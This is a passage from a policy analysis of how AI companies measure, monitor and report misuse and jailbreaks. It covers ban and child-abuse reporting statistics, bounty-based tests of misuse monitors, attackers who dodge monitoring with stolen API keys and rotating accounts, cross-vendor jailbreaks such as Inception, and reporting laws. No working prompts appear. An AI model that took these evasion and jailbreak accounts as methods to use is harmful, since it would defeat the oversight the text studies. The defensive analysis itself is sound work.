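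Criminals occasionally report flaws for money. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an attacker, apparently linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters, who claimed to have collected bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 for software flaws from two companies he had also broken into and extorted. Someone with a universal jailbreak could likewise use it for months and then report it to the developer for a bounty. When a company searches its traffic for earlier use of a jailbreak, it should include the accounts of the person who reported it.

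### Banned accounts

Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans in each half-year. The table combines figures from the February 2025, August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026 editions of its Transparency Hub.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned, as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
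| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Bans rose almost eightfold in the first half of 2026, but this is weak evidence that misuse rose, because the figure includes bans made on any ground. The two latest editions list breaches of the terms of service and of the rules on supported countries alongside breaches of the usage policy, so a person who signed up from an unsupported country counts as much as one who wanted help with a weapon. The wording was the same for the second half of 2025, so a change in wording doesn't explain the increase.

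A change in detection might explain it. Anthropic banned about 63,000 accounts a day, far too many for people to investigate one by one. A new tool for catching accounts created in bulk could add millions of bans even if the number of people who want to do harm stayed the same. Anthropic doesn't say whether this happened.

The appeals suggest that more of the bans were mistakes. Of the bans that were appealed, 11% were wrong. If the same share of all bans were wrong, Anthropic would have banned about 1.2 million accounts by mistake. The true number is probably lower, because people who know they did nothing wrong are more likely to appeal. But only 3.5% of banned users appealed, so nobody outside the company can tell how much lower.

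European transparency reports give more detail but are also easier to misread. OpenAI counts each action separately, so one piece of content can appear twice if the company removes it and closes the account. It also lists warnings under suspensions. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only the parts of Claude.ai that fall under the law, and only from May to December 2025. The two companies' figures therefore can't be meaningfully added together or used to rank the companies.

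### Reports of child sexual abuse material

The most detailed figures are for child sexual abuse material, because US law requires companies to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children when they become aware of it. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports for the first half of 2026, up from 75,027 in the first half of 2025. The count includes follow-up reports on serious cases, and OpenAI may report the same user or image more than once. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026.

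ChatGPT and Claude differ in their number of users and in what people can do with images, so the eightfold difference in reports doesn't show that ChatGPT is eight times as dangerous to children. Most of Anthropic's reports also concern what users uploaded rather than what Claude answered. In 12,614 of the 15,079 cases, an uploaded file matched the digital fingerprint of a known image. These matches show that users tried to put illegal material into the system, but they can't be used to tell whether a jailbreak got any out.

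Anthropic's earlier figures aren't comparable with its latest one. It reported 613 pieces of content in the first half of 2025 and 5,005 in the second, but its description of its methods changed between those periods from fingerprint matching alone to fingerprint matching plus classifiers. In 2026 it switched to counting reports instead of pieces of content, and its latest figure is 15,079. The increase from 613 therefore reflects more detection, a different unit and perhaps more abuse, in unknown proportions.

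A checkbox on NCMEC's reporting form led to a much larger misunderstanding. Companies can use it to mark a report "Generative AI", and NCMEC received 485,000 such reports in the first half of 2025, compared with 67,000 in all of 2024. Amazon sent 380,000 of them after scanning its AI training data and, by its own account, had reported no AI-generated images. The New York Times wrote of a flood of AI-generated abuse images, and Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* points out that the public, and even the sponsors of a Senate bill, misread the number for half a year. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026) quotes Amazon as saying that it deliberately set its scan to catch too much, which produced a high percentage of false positives.

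Human review would have removed many of these. OpenAI said that in 2024 a moderator checked each image its classifiers flagged before the company reported it.

NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* now breaks down the 1.5 million reports it received in 2025.

| What the report concerned | Number of reports |
|---|---|
| Amazon's scans of training data | 1.1 million |
| Other finds in training data | Over 12,000 |
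| Users who generated or possessed AI-made abuse material | Over 7,000 |
| Users who uploaded a file and asked for such material | Over 30,000 |
| Users who engaged with or altered an abuse file through AI, without a text prompt | Over 145,000 |
| Other uses, such as chats | Over 3,000 |
| AI involved, role unknown | Over 133,000 |

The third row is the most relevant to whether safeguards fail, and it contains less than 0.5% of the total. Even those 7,000 reports include people who only possessed the material, which may have come from a model without safeguards. The next row counts attempts without separating those that worked from those the safeguards stopped. A company that publishes misuse figures should at least separate the two, because blocked requests are evidence that the safeguards work and answered ones are evidence that they fail, although both show that people want the material.

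### Threat reports and real attacks

Companies also publish case studies of misuse they have stopped. Anthropic (2025) described a criminal who used Claude Code, its coding agent, to steal personal data on a large scale and extort the victims. The company's September 2026 report covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including Russian espionage against Ukrainian officials and a French advertising agency that ran about 70 fake news sites. These cases show that serious misuse happens, but they can't be used to estimate how much occurs, because Anthropic chose the most notable and novel ones and says they "aren't typical misuse".

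Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account from 0 to 100 for the risk it posed with the model's help. The share at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. They attribute the rise mainly to a change in what attackers do, though they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed.

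For better detection to explain the whole rise, Anthropic would have had to become about 2.5 times better at catching higher-risk accounts relative to lower-risk ones. There was about one higher-risk account for every two lower-risk ones in the first half, and about 1.3 for every one in the second. That is a large improvement for six months, so at least part of the rise is probably real. However, Anthropic picked these accounts because it had enough detail to classify their techniques, and attackers who run long operations leave more detail. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts for all reasons in the second half of 2025 alone, so the 832 accounts are a tiny and unusual group.

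Few public accounts establish that an attacker used a jailbreak. The clearest case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, saying the attackers had jailbroken Claude. Guru and colleagues report that the group broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries, using Claude Code to do much of the work autonomously. The jailbreak evidently worked through several stages of an attack, from scanning networks to collecting stolen data, which makes it dangerous whether or not it meets a strict definition of a universal jailbreak.

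Some attackers may not need a jailbreak. Much of their work, such as writing a scraper or sorting files, looks like ordinary programming that the safeguards have to allow. Others settle for less when the model refuses. The operator of a pro-Russian radio campaign in the Central African Republic wanted Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and he published claims from anonymous sources instead. A count of misuse cases therefore doesn't show how many involved jailbreaks. Companies could make their case studies much more useful by recording whether the attacker in each case got past a safeguard, stayed within what the safeguards allow, or failed.

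The September report found no malicious hacking with Claude Fable or Mythos models. That is mildly encouraging, but Fable 5 was publicly available for only about two months of the reporting period, and criminals who find cheaper models good enough have no reason to use it.

### How drug regulators read voluntary reports

Drug regulators have worked with similar evidence for decades. Doctors and patients can report suspected side effects to schemes such as Britain's Yellow Card, but the reports don't show how many people took the drug without trouble, and most side effects are never reported. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies and found that a median of 94% of side effects went unreported. The share ranged from 82% to 98% in the middle half of the studies.

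Multiplying the number of reports to correct for under-reporting could give a total several times too high or too low. If 94% of side effects go unreported, each report represents about 17 side effects, but it represents about 6 if the rate is 82% and 50 if it is 98%.

Regulators therefore compare reports with other reports. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is the share of a drug's reports that concern a particular side effect, divided by the same share for other drugs:

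$$\text{PRR} = \frac{a/(a+b)}{c/(c+d)}$$

Here $a$ is the number of reports that link the drug to the side effect and $b$ is the number of other reports about the drug, while $c$ and $d$ are the same two numbers for the comparison drugs. The ratio can be calculated without knowing how many people took each drug. If people report only 5% of side effects, but that rate is the same for every drug and every kind of side effect, the missing reports cancel out.

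In an invented example for AI models, 30 of 1,000 reports on a new model concern weapons, compared with 50 of 5,000 on older models. The shares are 3% and 1%, which gives a ratio of 3 with a 95% interval of about 1.9 to 4.7, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. A regulator who saw this ratio for a drug would investigate.

The company should read all 30 reports, merge the duplicates, try to reproduce the answers and test the new model on similar requests. This takes only a few hours, and if the reports describe real failures, the company has found a weakness that it might have missed among 6,000 complaints.

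But the ratio doesn't prove that the new model is three times as dangerous, because it can change even when weapons misuse doesn't. If 1,000 people also complain that the new model refuses harmless requests, its weapons reports become 30 of 2,000 and the ratio falls to 1.5, though those 30 reports are just as worrying as before. Publicity can raise the ratio, because a news story about the new model and weapons will prompt people to try it and send in reports.

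Companies have an advantage over drug regulators because they know how much people use each model. If users had 60 million conversations with the new model and 50 million with the older ones, the new model has 0.5 weapons reports per million conversations and the older ones have 1. By this measure the new model looks twice as safe, although its PRR is 3. The rate per conversation is misleading if users of one model are more willing to report, for instance because its report button is easier to find, and the PRR is misleading if one model attracts more complaints about other things. A company should calculate both and, if they conflict, find out which of these happened before drawing any conclusion.

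The comparison with drugs fails because people have different motives for not reporting. Patients who don't report a side effect are usually busy or don't connect it with the drug, and they would tell a doctor who asked. Someone who got help with a weapon will hide it from anyone who asks. The missing reports therefore don't cancel out in the proportional reporting ratio (PRR). A high PRR for weapons mostly reflects people who were alarmed or who tested the model out of curiosity, and a low one provides almost no information about people with bad intentions.

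### Testing the monitor with bounty traffic

A count of misuse from monitoring depends on how many cases the monitor misses. A bounty can measure this, and Anthropic intends to use its own programme to do so. Participants use a separate model name, so the company knows which traffic is theirs and can find cases where someone got past the safeguards and the monitor failed to flag it.

In an invented example, participants have 40 known successes and the monitor catches 34 of them, or 85%. In the same period, analysts confirm 17 cases of successful misuse in real traffic. If the monitor catches real attackers equally often, the true number is

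$$\frac{17}{0.85} = 20$$

so it missed about three. With only 40 test cases, the catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 93%, which gives a range of about 18 to 24 cases. The range would be somewhat wider if it also allowed for luck in which real cases the monitor happened to catch.

To test its monitoring, the company should copy the successful bounty conversations into a stream of ordinary traffic and remove the separate model name, because analysts who see that name will know they are looking at a bounty. The test should leave out failed attempts, since the live classifiers have already stopped them and they are much easier to spot. It should also cover the whole process, so a conversation that the monitor flags should count as caught only if someone reviews it before the company deletes it.

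Forty successes may be hard to collect. Anthropic's test of its production classifiers revealed only one high-risk flaw. To reach 40, a company with safeguards that good would have to count smaller successes, such as a detailed answer to one question, and most of these might come from a few people. If five participants account for all 40, the test is closer to five observations than to 40, since someone whose style gets past the monitor once will probably get past it again. The catch rate also applies only to the bounty's subject. A monitor that catches 85% of biology cases could do far worse on hacking, where attackers and defenders send similar requests.

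The more serious problem is that criminals hide, while bounty participants have no reason to. The September 2026 report describes a hacker who targeted European political parties and worked for a month entirely with stolen API keys, the codes that give a customer's software access to a model. He switched between keys so that his requests blended in with those of the rightful owners. The report also describes operators of influence campaigns who used foreign phone numbers and a succession of accounts to hide who they were.

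If some attackers are this careful, the estimate of 20 is too low, and even a small group of them can change it a lot. Suppose that 15 of the 17 confirmed cases involved careless attackers, whom the monitor catches 85% of the time, and the other two involved careful ones, whom it catches 10% of the time. There would then be about 18 careless attackers and 20 careful ones, for a total of about 38. The company can't calculate this total from its bounty, because the bounty included no careful attackers and so provides no way to estimate the 10% rate.

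The interpretation of a count of zero depends even more on the catch rate. If the monitor catches 85% of cases, it would miss two out of two only about 2% of the time, so finding none is good evidence that there are hardly any. If it catches 10%, there could be 28 cases and it would still miss all of them about 5% of the time. A company's report that it found no misuse is therefore weak evidence unless the company also publishes a catch rate for attackers who try to hide.

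The company could improve the estimate by paying some bounty participants extra if they succeed without the monitor flagging them, which would give it examples of more careful behaviour. It could also check whether the monitor had already found the real operations that outsiders report. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists partners and open sources among the ways Anthropic learns of misuse, and it learned of the radio campaign in the Central African Republic from a group that investigates Russian influence. If outsiders reported ten operations and the monitor had flagged only four, the catch rate for such operations would be about 40%, and 17 confirmed cases would suggest more than 40 operations in total.

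Tips are better evidence than bounty traffic because they concern attackers who were actually trying to hide. But they are more likely to reveal operations with visible results. A journalist can find a fake news site, whereas someone who collects instructions for a pathogen at home may leave no trace outside the company's logs.

### How long companies keep the evidence

Anthropic concedes that the 30-day data retention it introduced with Fable 5 "carries real costs" with customers. A law firm or a hospital, for example, may have promised its clients that confidential text won't be stored on anyone else's servers.

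A search of the last 30 days of records is enough when a jailbreak is discovered quickly, but it misses earlier uses of one that attackers have kept secret for longer. If people used a technique at a steady rate for 120 days before the company heard of it, the search will cover a quarter of the cases, so five matches would suggest about 20 in total. If the attackers stopped using it after the first two months, the search will find nothing, and the company may wrongly conclude that nobody ever used it.

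Companies can check whether they keep logs long enough by recording the date of the earliest match for each confirmed jailbreak technique. If that date is often the oldest day still on file, the company has probably deleted records of earlier uses.

Privacy law limits how long companies can keep conversations to search for misuse. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to keep personal data no longer than they need for their stated purpose, though it sets no general number of days. A company could more easily justify keeping a month of traffic to look for attacks than keeping five years of everybody's conversations in case a jailbreak turns up later.

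Some compromises on data retention preserve less evidence of misuse than they seem to. A company could delete most traffic after 30 days and keep only the conversations that its monitor flagged. This protects ordinary users well, but it deletes the misuse that the monitor missed. The company could instead keep a random 1% of conversations for a year, but this would probably miss rare attacks. If 100 million conversations include 20 cases of serious misuse, the sample will contain none of them about four times out of five. Random samples are still useful for measuring common problems, such as false alarms.

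Anthropic said in an early threat report that it had found cases of misuse with the help of Clio, a tool that identifies patterns across large numbers of conversations. A company could keep summaries of such patterns, without names or full text, for longer than it keeps the conversations themselves. Analysts could then see, for example, that a certain kind of request became common in March. They couldn't run a new detector on the deleted conversations, though, so the summaries would help only if they already included the right details.

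Bounty traffic at Anthropic has no such limit, because participants agree that the company may store and use their data indefinitely. Anthropic can therefore run every successful bounty jailbreak through each new version of its monitor and check whether the catch rate has improved. As with the secret bounty questions, the engineers who build the monitor shouldn't see all of these jailbreaks.

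## Passing reports to other companies and to authorities

A company can fix only its own models. If a jailbreak also works on a competitor's model, someone has to tell the competitor. Until then, an attacker can switch to another chatbot when one refuses. Authorities may also want to know, because they can warn likely victims or ask other companies to check their models.

Longpre and colleagues point out that developers have competitive reasons not to pass reports on, so the person who found the jailbreak usually has to do it. Someone who tells only one developer leaves the others' users exposed, but a bounty's confidentiality terms may forbid telling anyone else.

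### Two jailbreaks that worked on most chatbots

In spring 2025, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), the American centre that coordinates software repairs, dealt with two jailbreaks, each of which worked on many chatbots with almost the same wording. Its *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) lists eight services affected by one of them, Inception, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The other worked on all eight except Meta's. CERT/CC considered each jailbreak minor by itself but warned that their reach across so many services increased the risk.

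The companies got very different amounts of time before the centre published its note on 25 April.

| Company | When the centre told it | Days until publication |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI, DeepSeek | 6 March | 50 |
| Meta | 18 March | 38 |
| X (Grok) | 8 April | 17 |

The note doesn't explain the differences. The centre may have learned only later that the jailbreaks worked on Grok, or it may have struggled to find the right contact. Microsoft has no entry, although the note lists its Copilot as affected.

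The note is also weak evidence that the companies fixed the problem. It says that various companies sent statements and altered their services, but the only statement it includes is from DeepSeek, which called the finding a traditional jailbreak rather than a vulnerability in the system's architecture. The centre lists no statement received from the other six companies, so a customer of one of them can't tell whether it fixed the problem.

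Coordination worked better when only one company was involved. The CERT Coordination Center's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) describes a jailbreak that the centre reported to OpenAI in December 2024 and published 45 days later, after OpenAI had mitigated it. Staff at the centre had reproduced the jailbreak themselves. ChatGPT removed their prompt for violating its policies and then answered it anyway, several times in a row. Because the centre can check jailbreaks before forwarding them, its reports are more useful than unverified reports from strangers. Dave Kuszmar, who reported this jailbreak, later reported Inception to the centre too.

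### When to publish

Fixing a jailbreak can reveal the technique behind it. Anthropic points out that attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a public vulnerability report or a software patch. They can compare patched software with the old version to see what changed, but they can't do this with a hosted chatbot's classifier, because it runs on the company's servers. They can see only that certain prompts have stopped working, which is little help unless they already knew the prompts. The technique is more likely to leak through writing about the fix, such as a blog post or a researcher's account of the jailbreak.

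Models that anyone can download are a harder case, because an attacker can compare two versions directly and people who keep the old version never get the fix.

Suppose a jailbreak works on three companies' hosted models, and the companies need 5, 20 and 60 days to repair it. If the fastest company publishes the technique as soon as it has repaired its own model, others can copy it and use it on the remaining two companies' models for 15 and 55 days. If all three wait for the slowest company, nobody can copy the technique from a publication while it still works, but anyone who found it independently can use it on that company's model for 60 days without its customers knowing. Publishing after a fixed 30 days would leave the slowest company's model open to copied attacks for another 30 days, but would also give the company a good reason to hurry.

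Software companies publish details of a vulnerability partly so that customers know to install a patch. Chatbot users have nothing to install, so they gain very little from learning how a jailbreak works, but they do benefit from knowing that their product was affected and whether the company has fixed it. A sensible compromise is to publish the affected models and the repair dates on a set day, and share the technique only with developers who need to test for it.

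### Where a report can go

CERT/CC is one of several places that take reports about more than one company's models. The first three rows of the table draw mainly on Longpre and colleagues' comparison of reporting forms.

| Body | Does it accept a jailbreak that nobody has misused? | Does it pass reports on? | What it has published |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | Yes, for any company's model | Yes | Notes on individual jailbreaks |
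| MITRE ATLAS | Unclear, because its form is for incidents | Yes | A catalogue of attacks on AI systems |
| AI Incident Database | Yes | No | Public records of incidents |
| Frontier Model Forum | Yes, from its member companies | Yes, among members | Updates without numbers |
| Gold Eagle, the US clearinghouse | Its founding order mentions only software vulnerabilities | Yes, for those vulnerabilities | No list of participants |

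CERT/CC is the best choice for an outsider with a jailbreak that affects several companies. It accepts anonymous reports, contacts the companies and can publish the result. The AI Incident Database also accepts anonymous reports but doesn't coordinate with other organisations, so a developer may never hear about a report filed there. It is better for keeping a public record after the companies know. MITRE coordinates with other organisations but doesn't offer a route to public disclosure. The US cybersecurity agency CISA, which sponsors CERT/CC's notes, has its own form, but that form is for security incidents and suits an unused jailbreak badly. FLARE-AI's single form is meant to reach several of these bodies at once.

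Another route, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), is still only a plan. Members of an alliance of more than 120 technology organisations led by Nvidia proposed it in August 2026 as a place for companies to confidentially report AI security incidents and near misses. Under the draft, affected organisations would get timely notice and no single vendor could control the findings. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, who expects near misses to be the most valuable part because nobody publishes them. Other companies would learn from reports of an agent like theirs that probed a boundary and failed, or of a jailbreak that got four of five bounty questions answered.

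### Sharing among the largest developers

The Frontier Model Forum has the only established route in the table designed for developers to exchange jailbreaks directly. In March 2025 its members signed an agreement to share information about flaws (including jailbreaks), threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* lists the participants as Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They may use what they receive only for safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards, testing models or producing training data that closes a known gap. This presumably bars them from using a competitor's jailbreak in a sales pitch, a risk that would otherwise be a strong reason not to share it.

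According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026, members have exchanged whole repositories of jailbreaks. The Forum also says that sharing led to concrete improvements at member companies, but its updates don't give the number of jailbreaks, how quickly companies passed them on or how many the recipients fixed. The Forum could easily publish these figures without revealing any technique.

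The universal jailbreaks that FAR.AI found in Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro are a reason to doubt that sharing techniques is enough. They combined public methods, and according to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*, other developers already defend against these. Google DeepMind belongs to the Forum, and could have read about the methods even without being a member. Perhaps the sharing came too late to help this model, or Google gave priority to other work. Either way, Google probably needed its competitors' defences more than their lists of attacks. FAR.AI has published a minimum standard of attacks that a leading model should withstand, so developers can at least see what others have managed to block.

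xAI, whose Grok 4.5 did worst in FAR.AI's test, isn't among the six participants. The Forum plans to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other leading developers. For universal jailbreaks this should be a priority, since attackers won't care whether a model's maker has joined an industry group.

### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

The US government's clearinghouse mostly handles software vulnerabilities. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, gave the Treasury 30 days to form it with security agencies, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse's task is to coordinate the search for vulnerabilities, check them and organise repairs. The order doesn't mention jailbreaks.

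Gold (2026), in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*, reports that the government announced the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July and wouldn't say which companies take part. An official said that engineers from industry and government would jointly decide what to fix first, and that the project should stop companies from duplicating work on the same flaws. Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, reports that some experts called the government's promises overblown but thought the project could help organisations prioritise repairs.

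A jailbreak can still produce a finding that belongs in Gold Eagle. Suppose someone jailbreaks a model and it finds an unknown vulnerability in software that many banks use. The AI company has to block the jailbreak, and the software's maker has to fix the vulnerability. If the person who found it tells only the AI company, the banks remain exposed to anyone who discovers it another way. The AI company should therefore ask on its jailbreak reporting form whether the model found a vulnerability in somebody else's software, and send that part on separately.

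The US government can also learn about jailbreaks of Anthropic's models from Anthropic itself. When the controls on Fable 5 ended, the company promised to investigate significant jailbreaks quickly, notify the appropriate officials and share its new safeguards so that the officials can test them. It also promised to join the clearinghouse. The announcement doesn't define "significant" or set a deadline, and the promise binds only Anthropic.

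### Reporting laws and three cases

These routes are voluntary, but some laws require companies to report. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes sharing from incident reporting. Sharing is a continuing exchange in which participants learn from one another, while incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after an event that meets set criteria.

Three sets of rules matter most for developers of large models. The EU AI Act has serious-incident duties for general-purpose models, which its Code of Practice covers in more detail. These are separate from the Act's incident rules for high-risk systems, so a company should make sure its lawyers read the right part. In the United States, California has SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. A company should take each law's trigger, deadline and recipient from the current official text and write them into its procedure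 before it needs them. Four details make the most difference for jailbreaks:

- whether the law requires actual harm or also covers a serious risk of harm
- whether the model must have caused the harm or only contributed to it
- whether the deadline runs from the event, from when the company learned of it or from when the company confirmed it
- whether a report to one authority counts for any other.

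Three hypothetical cases involve a universal jailbreak for hacking. In case A, a bounty hunter reports it and the company finds no sign of misuse. In case B, analysts find in real traffic that someone has used it to write ransomware, but they know of no attack with that ransomware. In case C, criminals have used the ransomware on a hospital and patients have suffered serious harm.

| Case | If the law requires serious harm | If the law also covers a serious risk | Under Anthropic's promise to the US government |
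|---|---|---|---|
| A: bounty report, no misuse | May stay inside the company | Must report if the jailbreak adds enough risk | Notify if it is significant |
| B: found in real traffic, no known harm | May stay inside the company for now | Must report if the risk is serious enough | Notify if the jailbreak or the pattern of misuse is significant |
| C: contributed to serious harm | Must report, if contributing is enough | Must report, if contributing is enough | Notify |

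Case A is only a flaw, so it fits badly under any duty to report serious incidents, however dangerous the technique might be. Such a duty would let a company keep ten unused universal jailbreaks to itself, but would require a competitor to report a single jailbreak that had harmed someone.

In case B the answer could change within a day. Somebody has broken the company's rules, which makes this an incident in the broad sense that Longpre and colleagues use, but a law may require more than a broken rule before the company has to report. No harm is known yet, but the company should try to find out where the ransomware went. Even without a duty to report, it may want to warn the police or the likely target.

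Case C depends on proving the link between the jailbreak and the attack, and the company may hear of it only weeks later, from investigators. The company may then argue that the criminals could have got the same code from another model. This argument is relevant to how much harm the jailbreak added, but a law that covers indirect contributions might require a report anyway.

It also matters when the time limit starts. Suppose a company has ten days to report, criminals attack the hospital on 1 March, investigators tell the company on 20 March, and the company confirms the link on 5 April. If the ten days run from the attack, they end on 11 March, before the company knows anything. If they run from the tip, the company has until 30 March and must report before it is sure. If they run from confirmation, it has until 15 April, but it also has a reason to delay confirming the link.

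Any of these cases can turn into the next, so a company that decides not to report in case A or B should keep a dated record of that decision and the evidence it had at the time. If the jailbreak later contributes to serious harm, an authority will want to know when the company first heard of it.

### The dispute over compulsory reporting

The main argument for requiring companies to report severe jailbreaks before harm occurs is that other companies and likely victims still have time to act. A second developer could have tested its own model when the first one heard from the bounty hunter, before the attack on the hospital. A voluntary system depends on companies to report news that may embarrass them, and those with the weakest safeguards have the most reason not to.

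In June 2026, Senator Mark Warner made a similar argument about the clearinghouse, saying that a purely voluntary regime would put the banking system and national security at risk (FedScoop, *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent replied that the order struck a good balance between innovation and safety. Their disagreement applies only partly to jailbreaks, because they were discussing software vulnerabilities, where a reported flaw usually has a patch.

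Anthropic wants "strong regulation" to set the rules for sharing and testing, and to apply equally to all leading developers. It has an interest in this, because it has already promised to notify the government and a law would impose the same work on its competitors. But the point about equal treatment is sound, because if only the most open company reports, its model will look like the most dangerous one.

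Opponents worry about leaks. Longpre and colleagues warn that a central store of flaws would attract attackers looking for unrepaired ones. Each extra recipient also adds risk. If eight organisations each have an independent 5% chance of leaking a technique, the chance that at least one does is 34%. A law could reduce this risk by excluding the working prompt from the report to the authority. The authority would still learn which model is affected, how broad and severe the jailbreak is, and when the company expects to repair it. Other developers would need the technique for testing, but could get it through a smaller, better protected channel.

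Another worry is that authorities would receive too many trivial reports. The Frontier Model Forum argues that broad definitions would make serious cases hard to find and that vague ones would lead companies to report different things. It would prefer that companies share near misses voluntarily. Its members would have to comply with any such law, so they benefit from narrow rules, but the problem is real. FAR.AI found 697 universal jailbreaks in two models in a single test in July. At two hours each, reviewing them would take one official about 35 working weeks. A law should therefore let a company report variants together when one fix blocks them all.

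A law also needs a severity threshold. The Forum's rating scale could eventually provide one, but it covers only hacking. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope* reports that the Forum advises against relying on the scale while it collects comments. A threshold based on capability gain would exclude jailbreaks that yield nothing new. Since the company does the rating, the authority would have to check a sample of the jailbreaks rated just below the threshold.

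The fear that a report will get a model withdrawn is the hardest to dispel, because the Fable 5 order followed a report of a jailbreak that Anthropic considered minor. Moussouris told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the research behind it. A researcher might now keep quiet about a similar finding, especially if he needs the model for his own work, and a company might search less hard for jailbreaks in its own models. The executive order had stated that its section on frontier models didn't authorise compulsory licensing, but this did not stop the Commerce Department from using export controls ten days later.

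However, no law had compelled Amazon to tell officials about the jailbreak. They learned of it in a phone call, without an agreed severity rating or a comparison with weaker models. A formal report containing both might have led to a calmer decision. So the Fable 5 case is a stronger argument for limiting what authorities can do with a report than against reporting. For example, a law could require the authority to compare the jailbroken model with other available models before restricting it, except when an attack is already under way. The law couldn't rule out withdrawals entirely, since some jailbreaks will be bad enough to justify one.

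The Forum also warns that companies will share less with each other if sharing can trigger a legal duty. A company might not tell a competitor about a jailbreak because the competitor would then have to report it. The law could avoid this by basing the duty on what a company confirms about its own model, regardless of who told it. To stop companies from delaying confirmation, the law could give them a fixed number of days to test a credible report, then require them to notify the authority even if the result was still uncertain.

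A narrow duty along these lines looks worthwhile. It would cover universal jailbreaks with a large capability gain, require a short first notice without the prompt, and allow a fuller analysis later. The Forum makes a good case for that delay, because a company that must explain the cause within days will often get it wrong. The authority would also need staff who can judge the notices and contact other developers. If it can only file them, the law will create the risks of a central store without warning other companies.

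## Building risk indicators from the reports

A risk indicator is a number that a company tracks over time as a stand-in for a risk, having decided beforehand at what value somebody must act. A company can run a reporting channel, a bounty and a monitoring team and still have no rule for what to do when the numbers these produce get worse.

### What makes a number a risk indicator

"We received 60 jailbreak reports this quarter" isn't a risk indicator, because nobody can tell whether 60 is a lot and nobody has to do anything about it. To turn the reports into an indicator, a company has to settle six things:

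- how the number relates to harm (for example, the less time a skilled person needs to find a universal jailbreak, the more people can afford to look for one)
- what to divide by, since 60 reports from 100 hours of testing are worse news than 60 from 10,000
- when to measure, because a company that picks the date afterwards can wait for a good month
- the threshold, which it should write down before it sees the result
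- who owns the number and has to answer for it
- what the owner must do when the number crosses the threshold, such as restricting a function until a repair passes its tests.

The relation to harm is the hardest to settle because the worst harms are too rare to count. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A company that counted such events would record zero every quarter until the first one happened. So it has to track something that happens earlier and more often, and it may be wrong about how closely that predicts the harm.

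### How existing frameworks use indicators

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) adapts two kinds of indicator from risk management in older industries. A key risk indicator measures a source of danger, usually what the model can do. A key control indicator measures how well the protections work. The framework pairs a threshold for one with a threshold for the other, so a model that reaches a certain level of ability must have protections of a certain strength. In the paper's fictional example, a model that scores 60% on a hacking test called Cybench needs a particular level of security to keep the yearly risk of $500 million in damage below 1%. If the company can't reach that level of security, it must pause development.

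One suggested control indicator is the number of jailbroken interactions per month through a model's API. Monitoring can produce a figure close to this, but it isn't expressed as a share of all interactions. It also includes only the jailbroken interactions the company noticed, so better monitoring would raise the count even if the actual number stayed the same.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies that sign must monitor their most advanced models after release, and the suggested methods include user feedback, anonymous reporting channels and bug bounties. The companies must also tell the regulator the foreseeable conditions under which they could no longer justify the risk, and update their report if one occurs.

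The Code doesn't specify how many bounty finds trigger this. It requires measurable risk tiers based on the model's capabilities and leaves other measures optional. A company could make "two universal jailbreaks in one quarter" one of its conditions, or leave bounties out. CSET notes that companies must compare their risk estimates with criteria they defined beforehand. This makes it harder to move a threshold just before a launch, although each company still sets its own thresholds.

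OpenAI's framework relies mainly on capability thresholds. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* explains that a model triggers a response when it reaches the High or Critical level. For biology and chemistry, High triggers security controls and, if outsiders will use the model, safeguards against misuse. Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic (2026) describes as its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, also has capability thresholds. Anthropic clarified its threshold for AI research in April 2026.

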